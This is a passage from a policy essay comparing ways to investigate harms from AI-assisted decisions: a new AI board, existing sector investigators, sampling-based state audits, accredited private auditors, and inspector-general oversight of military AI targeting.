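The main difficulty is the range and number of cases. A board would have to understand fields as different as medicine and welfare law. The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, while Ms A's office alone makes 660 wrong stops a year. A new board would therefore have to leave almost all small harms uninvestigated.

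It could also be fragile. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to examine major cyber incidents, but gave it no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were examining an intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI board would need a statute that sets out its powers and its members' terms of office.

**Wider remits for existing sector bodies.** The NTSB already investigates automated cars, and it didn't need a new law to start because it had the powers and knew about roads. A health investigator would likewise know how doctors normally use a risk score. This is the quickest of the four options, but it leaves gaps. Many countries have no accident investigator for hiring, lending or benefits, where much of the harm from AI-assisted decisions occurs. An existing body that is also a regulator may have to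 judge its own earlier approval. A shared team of AI specialists could help these bodies test models, but nobody would be responsible for the sectors that have no investigator.

**State auditors can use sampling to investigate small, numerous harms.** Most people whose benefits are stopped by mistake will never get an investigation of their own, and many won't complain, but an auditor can find such cases by drawing files at random. Suppose the benefits office stops 400 claims a month for any reason, 55 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 stopped claims over a year would contain about 41 wrong ones, enough to estimate that the true share is between roughly 10% and 18%. The auditors would have to sample from stopped claims, because 300 files drawn from all the claims the office scores would contain only one or two wrong stops.

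Auditors could also trace the causes in those 41 files, though they usually only test whether a system meets requirements. The main objection is that their authority generally covers only public bodies and public money, so they could examine a benefits office but usually not a private insurer or employer. They also can't force a public body to change.

**Accredited private auditors.** Private firms can expand faster than public bodies, and they could work for employers and insurers as well as government. Accreditation could exclude firms that lack the skills. But a qualified auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if auditors must register and pass an examination. The Gujarat experiment suggests having a public body assign the auditor, pay a fixed fee from a fund that companies finance, and repeat some of the work. Without those changes,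 accreditation might mostly make weak audits look more trustworthy.

These proposals can be combined. For deaths and serious injuries, extending the remit of existing sector bodies seems the best start because it requires relatively little new law. State auditors are better suited to benefits decisions, and privately assigned work could cover hiring and lending. The case for a new board is strongest for faults in general-purpose models that appear in several sectors at once.

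### Classified military uses

None of these arrangements would work easily if a military used AI to help choose a target and the strike killed civilians. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The engrossed Illinois bill excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A civilian board would probably lack the security clearances, and the military could withhold the targeting data.

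The US Department of Defense has an inspector general with cleared staff and the power to demand documents. An investigation by the inspector general is more independent than one by the unit involved, but the secretary of defense can stop it to protect national security. Congress must then be told, which gives its committees a chance to object. Those committees can see classified material and summon officials. However, they have few people who could replay a targeting system, and their members may divide along party lines.

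After allegations that a 2010 raid in Afghanistan, Operation Burnham, had killed civilians, the New Zealand government appointed a former Supreme Court judge and a former prime minister to investigate. They examined classified evidence, partly in closed hearings, and published their report in 2020. They found that the military had repeatedly given inaccurate information about civilian casualties. They also recommended a permanent inspector general of defence outside the armed forces, and parliament created the office by law in 2023.

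That model seems the most suitable for an AI-assisted strike, provided the inspector general has technical staff and can start a case without the minister's permission. Ten years is too long to wait, because the AI model and its logs would almost certainly be gone. The military would need to preserve them automatically after any strike that may have killed civilians, and its contracts would have to require the same of the company that supplied the AI. The inspector general could then write a classified report for the people who have to fix the system, and a public one. The public report could disclose, for example, that a building was listed differently in two databases, without revealing how the military had compiled either of them.
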